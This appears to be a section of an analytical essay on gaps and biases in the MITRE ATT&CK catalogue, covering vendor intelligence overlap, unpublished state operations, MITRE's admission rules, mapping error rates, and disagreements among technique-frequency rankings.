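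Such contracts normally keep researchers out as well, but one member of the team had access as an intern at a customer of two leading vendors. The team studied 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. For the 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% of file fingerprints, 2.8% of internet addresses and 4.0% of domains appeared in both vendors' data. The largest overlap for any one group was 21%, for internet addresses. When both vendors listed the same item, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this is based on only a few dozen items.

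A method that biologists use to count fish in a lake gives a sense of what so small an overlap could mean. Suppose two vendors find a group's indicators independently of each other, and that each is equally likely to find any of them. If they find n₁ and n₂ indicators, with m in common, the total number is about

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two vendors each hold 1,000 indicators, with 77 in common, which is 4% of their combined list. The estimated total is then about 13,000, of which each vendor has found less than 8%. The true total could be much lower, because vendors watch different customers and regions, so their lists overlap less than they would by chance. It could also be higher if both vendors tend to find the same careless mistakes by attackers and miss everything else.

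A group can rent a new server for each victim and use the same technique every time, so two vendors with no addresses in common may still describe identical behaviour. Bouwman and his colleagues did not compare techniques, so their comparison is less alarming for ATT&CK than it looks. It does show that companies use the same group name for different evidence, and that one expensive subscription does not give a defender everything the industry knows.

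### What governments keep to themselves

Governments learn of intrusions from victims, allies and their own spying. They can classify what they know to protect a source or to keep watching the intruder. They can also compel some victims to report intrusions, but compelling a report does not make it public.

Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, tried to find out what the UK's mandatory incident reporting system collects. The regulations require operators of essential services, such as water and transport, to notify a regulator of incidents that seriously disrupt those services. The notifications eventually reach GCHQ, which is exempt from freedom of information law, so Ali and Hicks sent 22 freedom of information requests to the regulators and related bodies.

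The answers showed 103 notifications in 2024, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, counted 89 serious incidents in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks, whose research the NCSC funded, infer that the rules may miss around two thirds of serious incidents. That estimate is uncertain because the NCSC also helps organisations outside the regulated sectors and the two bodies define a serious incident differently.

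How the rules define an incident matters more here than the exact shortfall. A reporting duty that depends mainly on disruption will cover ransomware but miss a spy who copies files without disrupting anything. All five cyber incidents that reached the reporting threshold in English healthcare were ransomware. By contrast, 5 of the 14 advisories on real attacks that Ali and Hicks collected from the American agency CISA and its allies for 2024 concerned espionage. Those agencies chose which cases to publish, so the two sets were selected differently and neither gives the true share of espionage.

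The regulators also disclosed little about attack methods. The drinking water and transport regulators for England and Wales would not say what kinds of attack had occurred, and the water regulator cited national security. The health department had no record of how the ransomware gangs got in. Even a researcher with access to every notification would have had little to map to ATT&CK.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, widens the definition of an incident to include events capable of causing harm, and requires operators to notify GCHQ and their regulator at the same time. Officials would then presumably hear about more espionage but, as Ali and Hicks point out, the bill leaves open whether researchers would get the data. They also cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, but it covers all kinds of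 incidents, so it cannot be taken as the rate for state operations.

### Who publishes, and about whom

A few publishers produce a large share of the intrusion reports that are made public. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,509 technical reports from 2014 to 2023, totalling 24,215 pages. About half of the reports came from the 15 most productive sources, with Kaspersky and Trend Micro among the leaders. The team used a language model to extract details such as the attacker and the victim's country.

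| Most often named | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attackers' countries | China 232, Russia 229, Iran 125 |
| Groups | Lazarus (North Korea) 76, APT28 (Russia) 64, APT29 (Russia) 35 |
| Victims' countries | United States 174, South Korea 95, India 89 |

The first and last rows cover only the 20 countries that appeared most often as attackers or victims. Among these countries, recorded Chinese attacks on the United States outnumbered recorded American attacks on China by 31 to 1. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues describe this as an imbalance in offensive activity. That may be right, but the ratio could also arise if American operations are harder to detect, if Chinese victims publish less, or if Western companies withhold findings. If China actually attacked the United States three times as often as the reverse, a Chinese operation would need to be about ten times as likely as an American one to enter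 the collection. Different motives for not publishing might account for a gap of that size.

Their counts also depend on the volunteers and organisations that maintain the collections. The paper reports a steady decline in attacks after 2020, with the number of reports falling from 207 that year to 74 in 2023. One of its three source collections supplied 226 reports for 2020, many of which also appeared in the other two, but only 21 for 2023. The fall may therefore reflect a drop in collecting more than a drop in hacking. The team warns that its data for recent years are less complete, but still considers the whole sample representative. Adding more public sources can fill gaps in one collection, but it cannot recover operations that no publisher has disclosed.

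The argument about novelty has a limit, because only 204 of the study's reports (13.5%) described the use of a zero-day. An attack evidently doesn't need one to interest a publisher. Not all the reports gave the details that make a report useful to ATT&CK. The language model found how the attackers first got in for 79% of the reports, but in a test it missed about a quarter of the stated entry methods, so the true share is probably higher. Detection rules that other defenders could run directly appeared in 9%, which the team attributes partly to confidentiality agreements and continuing private investigations.

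### Exposing one's own side

Fox-IT's silence over Regin shows that a company may decline to expose a friendly government even when it has the evidence. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because such cases usually become known only when someone breaks the silence.

On 9 March 2018 Kaspersky described Slingshot, a campaign that had spread through hacked routers in Africa and the Middle East for at least six years, but did not attribute it to a country. Within two weeks, CyberScoop's *Kaspersky’s ‘Slingshot’ report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* cited current and former American intelligence officials who said Slingshot was a US military operation against members of ISIS and al-Qaeda, many of whom used internet cafés. A former official said that Kaspersky's report had probably already led the Americans to abandon some of their infrastructure. "We see it's a fish, and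 we have to catch it," Eugene Kaspersky, the company's head, told CyberScoop in defence of the decision to publish.

The officials spoke anonymously about a classified programme, so outsiders cannot check their account. Some technical clues support it. One Slingshot module shared the name Gollum with a tool in a leaked NSA memo, and the malware abused software drivers in a way researchers had otherwise seen only in two sets of tools linked to the NSA and the CIA. An American official found it hard to believe that Kaspersky had not known whose operation it was. A source close to the company replied that technical evidence alone could not have shown who was behind it.

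A Russian company has less reason than an American one to protect an American operation, and Kaspersky's large business in the Middle East put it in a position to find this one. Google's case is harder to explain by nationality. Schneier on Security's *Google’s Project Zero Finds a Nation-State Zero-Day Operation* quotes an investigation by MIT Technology Review into 11 zero-days that Google's researchers found and helped to fix. The flaws affected products such as Chrome, Safari, Windows and iOS, and the attackers had planted their code on websites that their targets visited. According to the magazine, the attackers were Western government operatives on a counterterrorism mission. According to CCDCOE's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre, the operation lasted nine months.

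Google had published the flaws without saying who was using them. Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* quotes the security researcher Michael Coppola, who accused Google of unilaterally destroying an ally's capabilities. Some Google staff thought that counterterrorism missions should be exempt from public disclosure. According to an MIT Technology Review passage reproduced in Hasnain's *Google's unusual move to shut down an active counterterrorism operation*, security companies regularly shut down friendly governments' exploits but rarely say so in public. If that is right, Google was unusual in publishing the flaws rather than in acting against an ally.

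A publisher can also withhold part of a discovery, as Google did. Defenders learned of the flaws and could install the fixes, but the technical reports did not link the flaws or the methods to a state. A reader looking up that state's known techniques would find nothing from this operation. As with Slingshot, the evidence is open to doubt because the public attribution comes from journalists, and neither they nor Google named the government.

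Chinese authorities have the opposite incentive. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which maintains the country's standard time. The ministry alleged that the NSA had spied on the centre's staff from 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service, and had then used 42 specialised tools against the internal network in 2023 and 2024. China's national computer emergency team published a technical analysis that likened some of the tools to NSA software leaked years earlier.

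The United States has not confirmed the accusation, which warrants caution because the ministry is a rival intelligence service that benefits from presenting the United States as an aggressor, and outside investigators cannot examine the centre's network. The resemblance to leaked NSA software is also weak evidence, since anyone could have copied it after the leak. But the Chinese investigators had access to the victim's machines, which most outside analysts never get.

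Western accusations call for some of the same caution. The NSA co-wrote the joint report that attributed BRICKSTORM to Chinese state hackers, and readers cannot inspect all the evidence for that judgement either. Google and Volexity also found the malware at other victims, which supports the report. The Chinese account has less independent support, and unless that changes, Western analysts who compile public reports may well leave it out. ATT&CK would then omit what may be a rare public description of a top-tier state at work.

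## How MITRE admits reports and turns them into entries

A published report affects ATT&CK only if MITRE's staff trust its source, find time to read it, and can match what it describes to an entry. *Design and Philosophy* (MITRE, 2020), a revision of Strom and colleagues' 2018 guide, explains how they decide. MITRE still refers contributors to the guide, although its website now sets a stricter test for new techniques.

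In the guide, MITRE acknowledges that it has little material to work with because "the vast majority of incidents discovered are not reported publicly." It gives no figure or source for this claim, which covers incidents of every kind. The claim agrees with what RAND's experts said about state attacks, but it does not show whether states' intrusions are more likely than criminals' to stay private.

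### What MITRE needs to add a technique

MITRE looks for evidence that attackers have used a technique "in the wild", meaning in real intrusions, not just in a laboratory or an exercise. The evidence can come from threat reports, conference talks, blogs, social media, code repositories or malware samples. The guide sorts this evidence into four categories, only one of which requires a public report of an attack.

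| MITRE's category | Evidence that attackers use the technique | Enough for a new technique in 2020? | Enough under the current website? | Enough to link it to a group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | A public source | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the source names the group |
| Reported, non-public | A private source, though the technique itself is publicly known | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Underreported | Circumstantial, or too sensitive to share | At MITRE's discretion | Possibly | No |
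| Unreported | None, but researchers may have published the technique | At MITRE's discretion | No | No |

The "unreported" category included some offensive research, in which security specialists look for new ways to attack networks. Red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, often use the results. MITRE admitted this research because real attackers had been known to adopt published techniques. A method could therefore enter the catalogue before anyone had caught a state using it, which slightly reduced the visibility bias.

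MITRE now says on its *Contribute* page that it does not add hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, or behaviour that only red teams have used. An older version of the page had no such exclusion. However, MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still mention public research on new techniques as a source. The two pages are hard to reconcile, but the exclusion is probably the better guide to current practice because it is more specific and MITRE evidently added it on purpose.

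The stricter test keeps far-fetched attacks out of the catalogue, but the defenders it hurts are mainly those worried about attackers that nobody catches. MITRE also gives priority to commonly used behaviour, so a technique that one state uses a few times a year is even less likely to be added.

### What MITRE needs to link it to a group

The rule for group pages is stricter. Each technique on a group's page should cite a public source that explains how the group used it, so that readers can check the claim.

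Suppose a bank's security team catches an intruder using an unfamiliar method and tells MITRE in confidence. Under the 2020 rules, MITRE could add the technique without naming the bank if the method itself was publicly known. But even if the bank was certain who the intruder was, MITRE could not add the technique to the intruder's page until somebody published a report. A published report that doesn't name the attacker also adds nothing to any group's page, though MITRE can cite it in its description of a technique. Google's account of the zero-days in the Western counterterrorism operation, which named no state, is one such report.

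MITRE also judges a source by whether the publisher has been reliable in the past, whether other sources agree, whether the analysis states its evidence and gaps, and whether the text contains spelling mistakes. It also considers whether analysts in the security community widely use and respect the source. This last test is a sensible one for quality, but it favours established companies. A Chinese government report on the NSA might fail it with Western analysts even if the report was accurate.

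MITRE does not accept "leaked or classified information from any corporation or government" as a basis for threat intelligence. The 2018 edition did not state this rule. MITRE gives no reason for it, but it works for the US government, which still treats its secrets as classified after they leak. The rule excludes leaked documents but not the subjects they cover, so MITRE can still use a security company's public analysis of the same malware.

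MITRE's refusal of leaks and its newer refusal of laboratory work reinforce each other. Suppose a state's method becomes known only through a leak, and researchers then publish a working copy. In 2020 MITRE could have added the technique based on the researchers' work, without linking it to the state. Today MITRE would treat their copy as a laboratory demonstration, and it might not accept the leaked document as evidence of use. It would then not add the technique until someone caught an attacker using it and reported it. MITRE may be more flexible in practice, because the refusal of leaks appears in its rules for groups and software, not in those for techniques.

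### What happens to the details

When MITRE's staff accept a report, they decide whether each behaviour needs its own entry. They ask whether defenders would detect or prevent it differently from behaviour already in the catalogue, and whether a separate entry would help users. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a poorly protected web form. They place it under Exploit Public-Facing Application because it is one way of exploiting a flaw in a public-facing program.

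That entry covers both an amateur who exploits a ten-year-old flaw in a neglected website and a state that uses a zero-day against a firewall. Many differences between ordinary and top-tier operations are in how they carry out the same technique, and an analyst loses these differences by reducing a report to a list of techniques. A defender may recognize all of a state's techniques and still be unable to stop the state's versions of them.

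Three further rules affect how complete a group's page looks:

- Analysts should not fill gaps by guessing. If a report mentions web traffic but not which port it used, they should not assume the usual one.
- If malware performs a technique without the attacker's direct involvement, the technique belongs on the malware's page. The group's page then links to the malware.
- If a report is specific enough to support a sub-technique, analysts link the group to that and not to the broader technique as well.

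All three are reasonable, but they mean that a reader who looks only at the list of techniques on a group's page will miss some of what MITRE knows about the group.

### The reports MITRE does not use

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) compared ATT&CK with Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and attackers run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. The researchers wanted to know whether defenders could identify an attacker from its behaviour alone. They used version 15.1 of ATT&CK, whose main release came out in April 2024, and a February 2025 copy of Malpedia.

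| | ATT&CK | Malpedia | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses of reports | 930 | 15,699 | 522 |
| Websites that the reports came from | 218 | 2,002 | 194 |
| Groups | 152 | 800 | 145 |
| Pieces of software | 794 | 3,367 | 498 |

ATT&CK cited about 3% of the addresses in Malpedia. This figure overstates how much MITRE missed, because the Malpedia copy was ten months newer. Malpedia also aims to cover all malware, including much that has no connection with any group in ATT&CK. Many of Malpedia's extra groups are little more than a name and a few reports. Only 220 of its 800 groups had any software linked to them, compared with 138 of ATT&CK's 152.

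Saha and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise partly because ATT&CK accepts contributions only from selected organisations. On its website, though, MITRE invites anyone to contribute and thanks hundreds of contributors, many of them individuals. A shortage of staff time seems a more likely explanation. MITRE tells users who ask why their favourite group is missing that it tries to include most threat reporting but "can only get to so much".

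The catalogue's growth fits that explanation. According to MITRE, the enterprise section had 159 groups in October 2024 and 178 two years later. (The overall total fell from 186 to 182 only because the earlier figure counts a group once for each section it appears in.) The net gain of 19 groups is small compared with the hundreds that Malpedia lists and ATT&CK does not.

A shortage of time can distort the catalogue even if MITRE skips reports at random. Skipping reports has little effect on what ATT&CK shows about attackers with many reports, but it can remove the only evidence about an attacker with one. In the invented example from the start, the criminals had 100 expected records and the top-tier state had 0.25. If MITRE had time for only a tenth as many reports, and both attackers' chances of admission fell equally, the criminals would still have ten expected records, and a link would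 be almost certain. The state's chance of even one record would fall from 22% to about 2.5%.

### Techniques without a group

Saha and colleagues also counted how many groups ATT&CK linked to each of its 839 techniques and sub-techniques.

| Number of groups linked | Techniques and sub-techniques | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 388 | 46% |
| One | 147 | 18% |
| 2 to 37 | 287 | 34% |
| 38 or more | 17 | 2% |

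The most widely shared entry, Malicious File, in which the attacker gets a user to open a harmful file, was linked to 79 of the 152 groups. Nearly half the entries were not linked to any group. Saha and colleagues see this as a sign that the group pages are incomplete, since MITRE presumably added each entry because some attacker had used the technique.

MITRE's rules account for part of the gap. MITRE can add a technique on evidence that would not support a link to a group, and a technique that only malware performs appears on the malware's page. The count also includes 202 entries for mobile devices and industrial control systems, for which ATT&CK has few groups. But even if all 202 lacked a group, 186 of the 637 enterprise entries (29%) would still have none.

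The rule on sub-techniques also makes some common behaviour look rare. Saha and colleagues list Input Capture as a technique that ATT&CK linked only to APT39, an Iranian group. Many groups capture input by recording their victims' keystrokes, but MITRE files that under the sub-technique Keylogging.

Other gaps are harder to explain away. ATT&CK linked only APT28 to Network Denial of Service, although flooding a network with traffic is a common attack. Saha and colleagues also searched 4,414 of Malpedia's reports, each about a single group, for the codes that ATT&CK gives its techniques, such as T1498 for Network Denial of Service. They found codes for 626 techniques, 248 of which ATT&CK had not linked to any group.

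They then ran the same search on the reports that ATT&CK cites. Of 920 reports, 122 contained codes, covering 470 different techniques. The whole catalogue linked only 451 techniques to groups, so at least 19 techniques that appeared by code in MITRE's own sources had no group. The true number could be much higher if many of the 451 were not among the 470, but Saha and colleagues do not report the overlap.

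A code may be missing for a good reason. The report may assign the technique to malware rather than to the group, use a code that MITRE has since withdrawn, or make a claim that MITRE's staff rejected. Even so, Saha and colleagues have good grounds for concluding that MITRE's staff do not extract techniques systematically. The other 87% of reports contain no codes, so the staff had to recognise each technique from a prose description, which is harder.

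### How often people and software get the mapping wrong

Researchers usually test this by giving the same text to two people and measuring their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance is important because any one technique is absent from most sentences, so two careless readers would agree most of the time. Suppose two people each mark a technique in 20 of 2,000 sentences, and 14 of those are the same. They agree on 99.4% of the sentences, but kappa is only 0.70 because each missed six sentences that the other marked.

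Three studies from 2026 found agreement at about that level. For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), annotators labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. Their average kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 49 of these (43%) did not exceed the researchers' quality threshold of 0.7. The annotators did not have to choose between sub-techniques, which would have been harder.

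In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers only had to judge whether 147 existing mappings matched MITRE's definitions. Their agreement was 0.67, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-misses. Annotators in *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached 0.76 after training and with written guidance on the cases that had caused the most disagreement. A good part of the error therefore seems to come from unclear instructions rather than from the reports themselves.

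None of these studies tested MITRE's own staff, who know the catalogue best. Two people can also agree and both be wrong. But some of the difficulty comes from the catalogue itself. Saha and colleagues point out that an analyst who finds a rootkit (malware that hides deep in a system) in a device's firmware could choose among three entries: Rootkit in the enterprise section, another Rootkit in the industrial section, and System Firmware. Firmware is also one of the best places for a capable state to avoid detection, so analysts get little practice with such cases.

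Repeated reporting corrects many omissions. If an analyst has a 30% chance of overlooking a technique in any one report, and the errors are independent, the chance of overlooking it in all three reports about a group is about 3%. A group with many reports will therefore probably be linked to the technique eventually, while the chance of omission stays at 30% for a group with only one. Each extra report is also another opportunity to add a false link, so the pages of frequently reported groups may contain more false links.

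Automated tools also benefit from having several reports on the same case. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated methods on 90 reports about three cases: the compromise of SolarWinds' software updates, the backdoor in the open-source compression tool XZ Utils, and attacks through a flaw in the logging component Log4j. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the method's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers it finds. Pooling the reports on a case raised F1 by about 26%, and most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports.

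Even with pooling, the best score was 78.6% for SolarWinds and 54.9% for XZ Utils. Up to a third of the errors came from confusing techniques with similar descriptions. About four fifths of those confusions were between techniques that serve the same tactic, so a defender would have the attacker's goal right but the method wrong. The only language model in the test was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

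In a trial, Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4, also an old model by now, a report on a group called Lyceum, after removing a table of eight techniques that ATT&CK had reproduced exactly. GPT-4 returned 11 techniques. Two were in the table, two were valid additions and seven were wrong. For one of the seven, Remote System Discovery, GPT-4 wrote that the report did not mention the technique but that many backdoors do something similar. This kind of error matters whatever the model. MITRE's rules forbid such guesswork, and it is especially misleading for an unusual attacker because it fills gaps in the evidence with what ordinary attackers do.

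### Whether criminals are over-represented

ATT&CK's history suggests that it contains too few criminals, although people who doubt its usefulness against top-tier states sometimes say it contains too many. MITRE created it to document persistent, targeted attackers, and for years its tactics mainly described the theft of information. MITRE added the Impact tactic, which covers damage and disruption, only in 2019, citing the rise of targeted ransomware among other reasons. Version 14, in October 2023, extended the enterprise section to financial theft and voice phishing (phishing by phone). A year later, in the notes to version 16, MITRE reported continued improvements in its coverage of criminals.

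MITRE's release notes count groups by section, not by motive, and some groups would be hard to classify by motive. APT38 robs banks for the North Korean state, and APT41 has combined spying for China with crime for its members' profit. But a rough comparison with all known intrusions does not need an exact count.

*Growing link between cybercriminals and state hackers raises security concerns* reports that Mandiant responded to nearly four times as many financially motivated intrusions as state-linked ones in 2024, so criminals accounted for about 80% of the two combined. SC Magazine UK's *Third of Attacks Attributed to Nation State Threat Actors* reports a narrower gap. It cites figures from the security company Cognyte, which attributed 49% of attacks in 2024 to financially motivated criminals and 36% to states, making the criminals' share of the two 58%.

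If each of ATT&CK's 182 groups were either criminal or state-linked, about 146 would have to be criminal to match Mandiant's ratio and 105 to match Cognyte's. Numbers that high are implausible in a catalogue that focuses mainly on persistent, targeted groups. Intrusions and groups are different units, since one gang can attack hundreds of companies, but comparing groups with groups leads to the same conclusion. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025. At that share, ATT&CK would have 29 espionage groups, but it has more than that publicly linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea alone.

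These baselines include only detected intrusions, so they probably understate states' share of intrusions. The correction would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of ATT&CK's groups are criminal. Criminals would be over-represented only if they were behind less than a quarter of all intrusions. For that to be true, the ratio of state to criminal intrusions would have to be at least 12 times as high as in Mandiant's figures.

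The answer changes if the baseline is the harm a particular defender fears. The table keeps the assumption that a quarter of the groups are criminal, and the last two baselines are also invented.

| Baseline | Criminals' share of the baseline | Criminals' share of ATT&CK divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's cases, 2024 | 80% | 0.3 |
| Cognyte's attacks, 2024 | 58% | 0.4 |
| Harm that a hospital expects from intruders | 90% | 0.3 |
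| Harm that an AI developer expects from theft of its model weights | 5% | 5 |

The same ATT&CK catalogue contains too few criminals for a hospital's needs and five times too many for an AI developer's. Google Cloud argues from the hospital's perspective that national security specialists give cybercrime too little attention, since a ransomware gang can disrupt patients' care as badly as a state can.

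The developer could ignore the criminal groups, but most of the remaining evidence would probably still come from states' OC4 operations. The links would not help separate these from OC5 operations, because MITRE does not record how much a state was prepared to spend.

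## What counts in ATT&CK measure, and how much they miss

The simplest way to rank techniques in ATT&CK is to count the groups linked to each one. Saha and colleagues list Malicious File with 79 groups, followed by Ingress Tool Transfer (copying tools from outside into the victim's network) with 76 and Spearphishing Attachment (a tailored email with a harmful file) with 72. Each count includes every group that MITRE has ever linked to the technique, however often the group used it, so a group that sent one such email in 2012 adds as much to the total as a group that sends them every day.

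The totals also count past and current use alike, because a link stays on a group's page after the group has changed its habits. According to Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026*, intruders got in by email phishing in 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 and 6% in 2025, yet the total for Spearphishing Attachment can only rise, apart from corrections. BEACON, the backdoor in Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that attackers often misuse, turned up in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025, but the groups that once used it are still linked to it.

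The number of techniques linked to a group depends heavily on how much people have written about it. The average is 23, but half the groups have 14 or fewer, while North Korea's Lazarus has 92. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) examined 667 of the reports that ATT&CK cites and found 10,370 mentions of techniques, or between 15 and 16 per report. Half of ATT&CK's groups therefore have fewer techniques on their pages than an average report describes. This is partly because techniques that malware performs belong on the malware's page, but many short pages probably describe only one or two intrusions.

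Counting reports instead of groups also changes the order. Rahman and his co-authors found that the most common behaviour was collecting information about the victim's operating system and network. System Information Discovery ranks only tenth by number of groups, with 46.

### Counting detections

MITRE's appeal for raw detections led to the Sightings Ecosystem, which comes closer to counting actual use. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which companies fund, runs the project and released its second edition, *Sightings Ecosystem v2.0.0*, in 2024. Contributors include the security company Fortinet, the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, the bank JP Morgan Chase and Verizon's business arm. Each sends records of times its tools or analysts detected a technique, and the Center removes identifying details and converts the records to one version of ATT&CK.

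The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* covers about 1.6 million sightings from 198 countries between August 2021 and September 2023. Fifteen techniques accounted for 82% of them. The most frequent was Command and Scripting Interpreter, in which attackers run commands through tools built into the operating system, such as PowerShell.

Threat reports and group pages are much less concentrated on a few techniques than detections are. In the reports Rahman and colleagues studied, 19 techniques made up 37% of the mentions, and the ten most widely shared techniques make up about 17% of the links on ATT&CK's group pages. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some count sub-techniques separately, but I would expect a gap this wide. An intruder who runs hundreds of commands using one technique can set off hundreds of detections. A report mentions the technique once, and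 ATT&CK links it to the group once, however many reports mention it.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* warns about limits in the Center's own data. Machines generated and labelled most of the records, and nobody checked them by hand. Analysts also label the same event differently. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and starts a program through PowerShell, one analyst may record Valid Accounts and another PowerShell. Most sightings came from Windows computers and from activity with an ordinary user's privileges, so the data contain little about the network devices, hypervisors and firmware where a capable intruder is hardest to see.

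Manufacturing companies supplied twice as many sightings as any other sector. This surprised the Center, which had expected more sightings from the technology and professional firms that threat reports usually cover. The difference may reflect how much those reports leave out, or just who the contributors' customers are.

The data is least reliable for tracking changes over time. Scheduled Task/Job, in which attackers set a program to run at a chosen time, was the most frequent technique in the first edition but was not in the top fifteen in the second. Attackers are unlikely to have given up such a convenient method. The Center says such shifts may reflect changes in what defenders can detect more than changes in what attackers do.

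Detections also depend on somebody having already written a rule. Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' networks for intruders, maps its detection rules to ATT&CK and then counts the techniques in confirmed threats, according to its *Top techniques*. Its methodology page says that unexpected techniques rarely reach the top 10, 20 or even 30. That could be because attackers use few techniques, but a company that searches mainly for known techniques would get the same result even if they used many, because it wouldn't count a technique without a rule, however often attackers used it.

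### Where the rankings differ

The research firm Cyentia, with the security company Tidal Cyber, tried to build a consensus ranking of ATT&CK techniques from 22 public sources. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) found that 70 of the catalogue's 193 techniques (36%) appeared in none of the sources, and only 45 appeared in five or more.

The sources were hard to combine. Some gave counts, some ranks, and two only shades of colour. Eleven gave percentages, but some were shares of cases, others of detections or of all techniques observed. One source put Data Encrypted for Impact, the encryption of a victim's files, at 100% because it had studied only ransomware cases. Cyentia converted everything to ranks and averaged them.

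It then compared four types of source: automated sensor data, incident responders, companies that monitor networks for clients, and collections of publicly known incidents. Command and Scripting Interpreter was the only technique to make the top ten for three of the four types. Nine of the top ten techniques from publicly known incidents were in no other type's top ten. This is a bad sign for ATT&CK, which also relies mostly on public accounts. Cyentia, which had produced one of those collections, suspected that public accounts contain less technical detail than an investigator's findings.

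Rankings from 2026 differ just as much. Mandiant bases its ranking on full investigations, in which staff try to reconstruct everything an intruder did. The security company Picus ranks techniques by how often it finds them in malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion* reports that Picus analysed over 1.1 million malicious files from 2025, and that Process Injection, in which malware hides inside a legitimate program, came first at 30%. A Chinese listing of the same study, Picus' *2026红色报告* (2026), gives the order of the techniques ranked below Process Injection.

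A third ranking comes from the AI developer Anthropic, which sees neither the victim's network nor the malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and mapped what the users had asked its model, Claude, to do.

| Source | What it counts | The four most frequent, in order |
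|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, from Saha and colleagues | Groups ever linked, to April 2024 | Malicious File; Ingress Tool Transfer; Spearphishing Attachment; PowerShell |
| Center for Threat-Informed Defense | Detections, 2021–2023 | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Obfuscated Files or Information; Ingress Tool Transfer; Modify Registry |
| Cyentia | Average rank across public sources, 2022–2023 | Account Discovery; Command and Scripting Interpreter; System Owner/User Discovery; Application Layer Protocol |
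| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Investigations, 2025 | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Data Staged; File and Directory Discovery; Remote Services |
| Picus | Malicious files, 2025 | Process Injection; Command and Scripting Interpreter; Credentials from Password Stores; Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion |
| Guru and colleagues (Anthropic) | Banned accounts, 2025–2026 | Develop Capabilities; Obfuscated Files or Information; Data from Local System; Impair Defenses |

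Of the first nine techniques in Picus's list, only Command and Scripting Interpreter is also in Mandiant's top ten. Malware often has to hide inside another program, but it seldom gathers stolen files in one place for collection (Data Staged), because the intruder usually does that by hand. Elastic's *Unveiling malware behavior trends*, which similarly counts techniques in more than 100,000 Windows samples, states that it leaves out long-term and interactive activity, which is most of what a careful spy does. The intruders behind BRICKSTORM relied on valid credentials and the victim's own administration tools, so a count based on malware files would miss nearly all of their activity.

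Red Canary's list also differs. The top techniques chapter of its *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) covers Data from Cloud Storage, Malicious Copy and Paste (tricking users into pasting a harmful command) and Steal Application Access Token. None of these is among Mandiant's ten most frequent techniques or ten most frequent sub-techniques.

Most of the lists agree on only one technique, Command and Scripting Interpreter, and it ranks high partly because MITRE defined it so broadly. It covers every way of running commands on every operating system, and Mandiant saw it in 46% of its cases. Its two most common sub-techniques, Windows Command Shell and PowerShell, each appeared in about a quarter of cases. If MITRE had made these two separate techniques, neither would have made Mandiant's top five, and Data Staged would have come first at 40%.

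A high rank does not mean that a technique is dangerous, either. BRICKSTORM turned up in 1.2% of Mandiant's investigations, less than half the share of the Akira ransomware. The number of techniques an attacker uses also doesn't show how dangerous it is. Guru and her co-authors gave their highest risk score to an espionage campaign that used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium risk. The campaign differed in its use of an AI agent that carried out one stage after another with little human help, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

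### When agreement proves little

*Zoom. Enhance!*, by the log-analysis software vendor Splunk, compared rankings from Mandiant, Red Canary, the Sightings Ecosystem and CISA for 2020 to 2022. Each organisation's ranking was fairly stable from year to year, but the four did not agree well. In 2022, for example, Obfuscated Files or Information appeared in 51% of Mandiant's cases, 19% of Red Canary's and 14% of CISA's alerts.

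Splunk suggests that the rankings are stable because each organisation keeps using its own tools and methods. If so, a technique's steady position partly reflects those tools and methods. Sudden changes can also reflect how an organisation works. Red Canary's figure for Command and Scripting Interpreter went from 5% to 53% in two years, while Mandiant's rose from 30% to 45%. Attackers are unlikely to have increased their use of the technique tenfold against only one company's customers, so much of the increase probably came from how Red Canary detected or counted it.

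The usual remedy is to trust findings that several sources share. Splunk's *Macro ATT&CK for a TTP Snack* (2024), a later edition, recommends starting with techniques that appeared in more than 20% of incidents on average over five years and that at least three of the four sources ranked highly. This is sensible advice for an ordinary company, because when several sources with different customers and methods all report a technique often, attackers almost certainly use it often.

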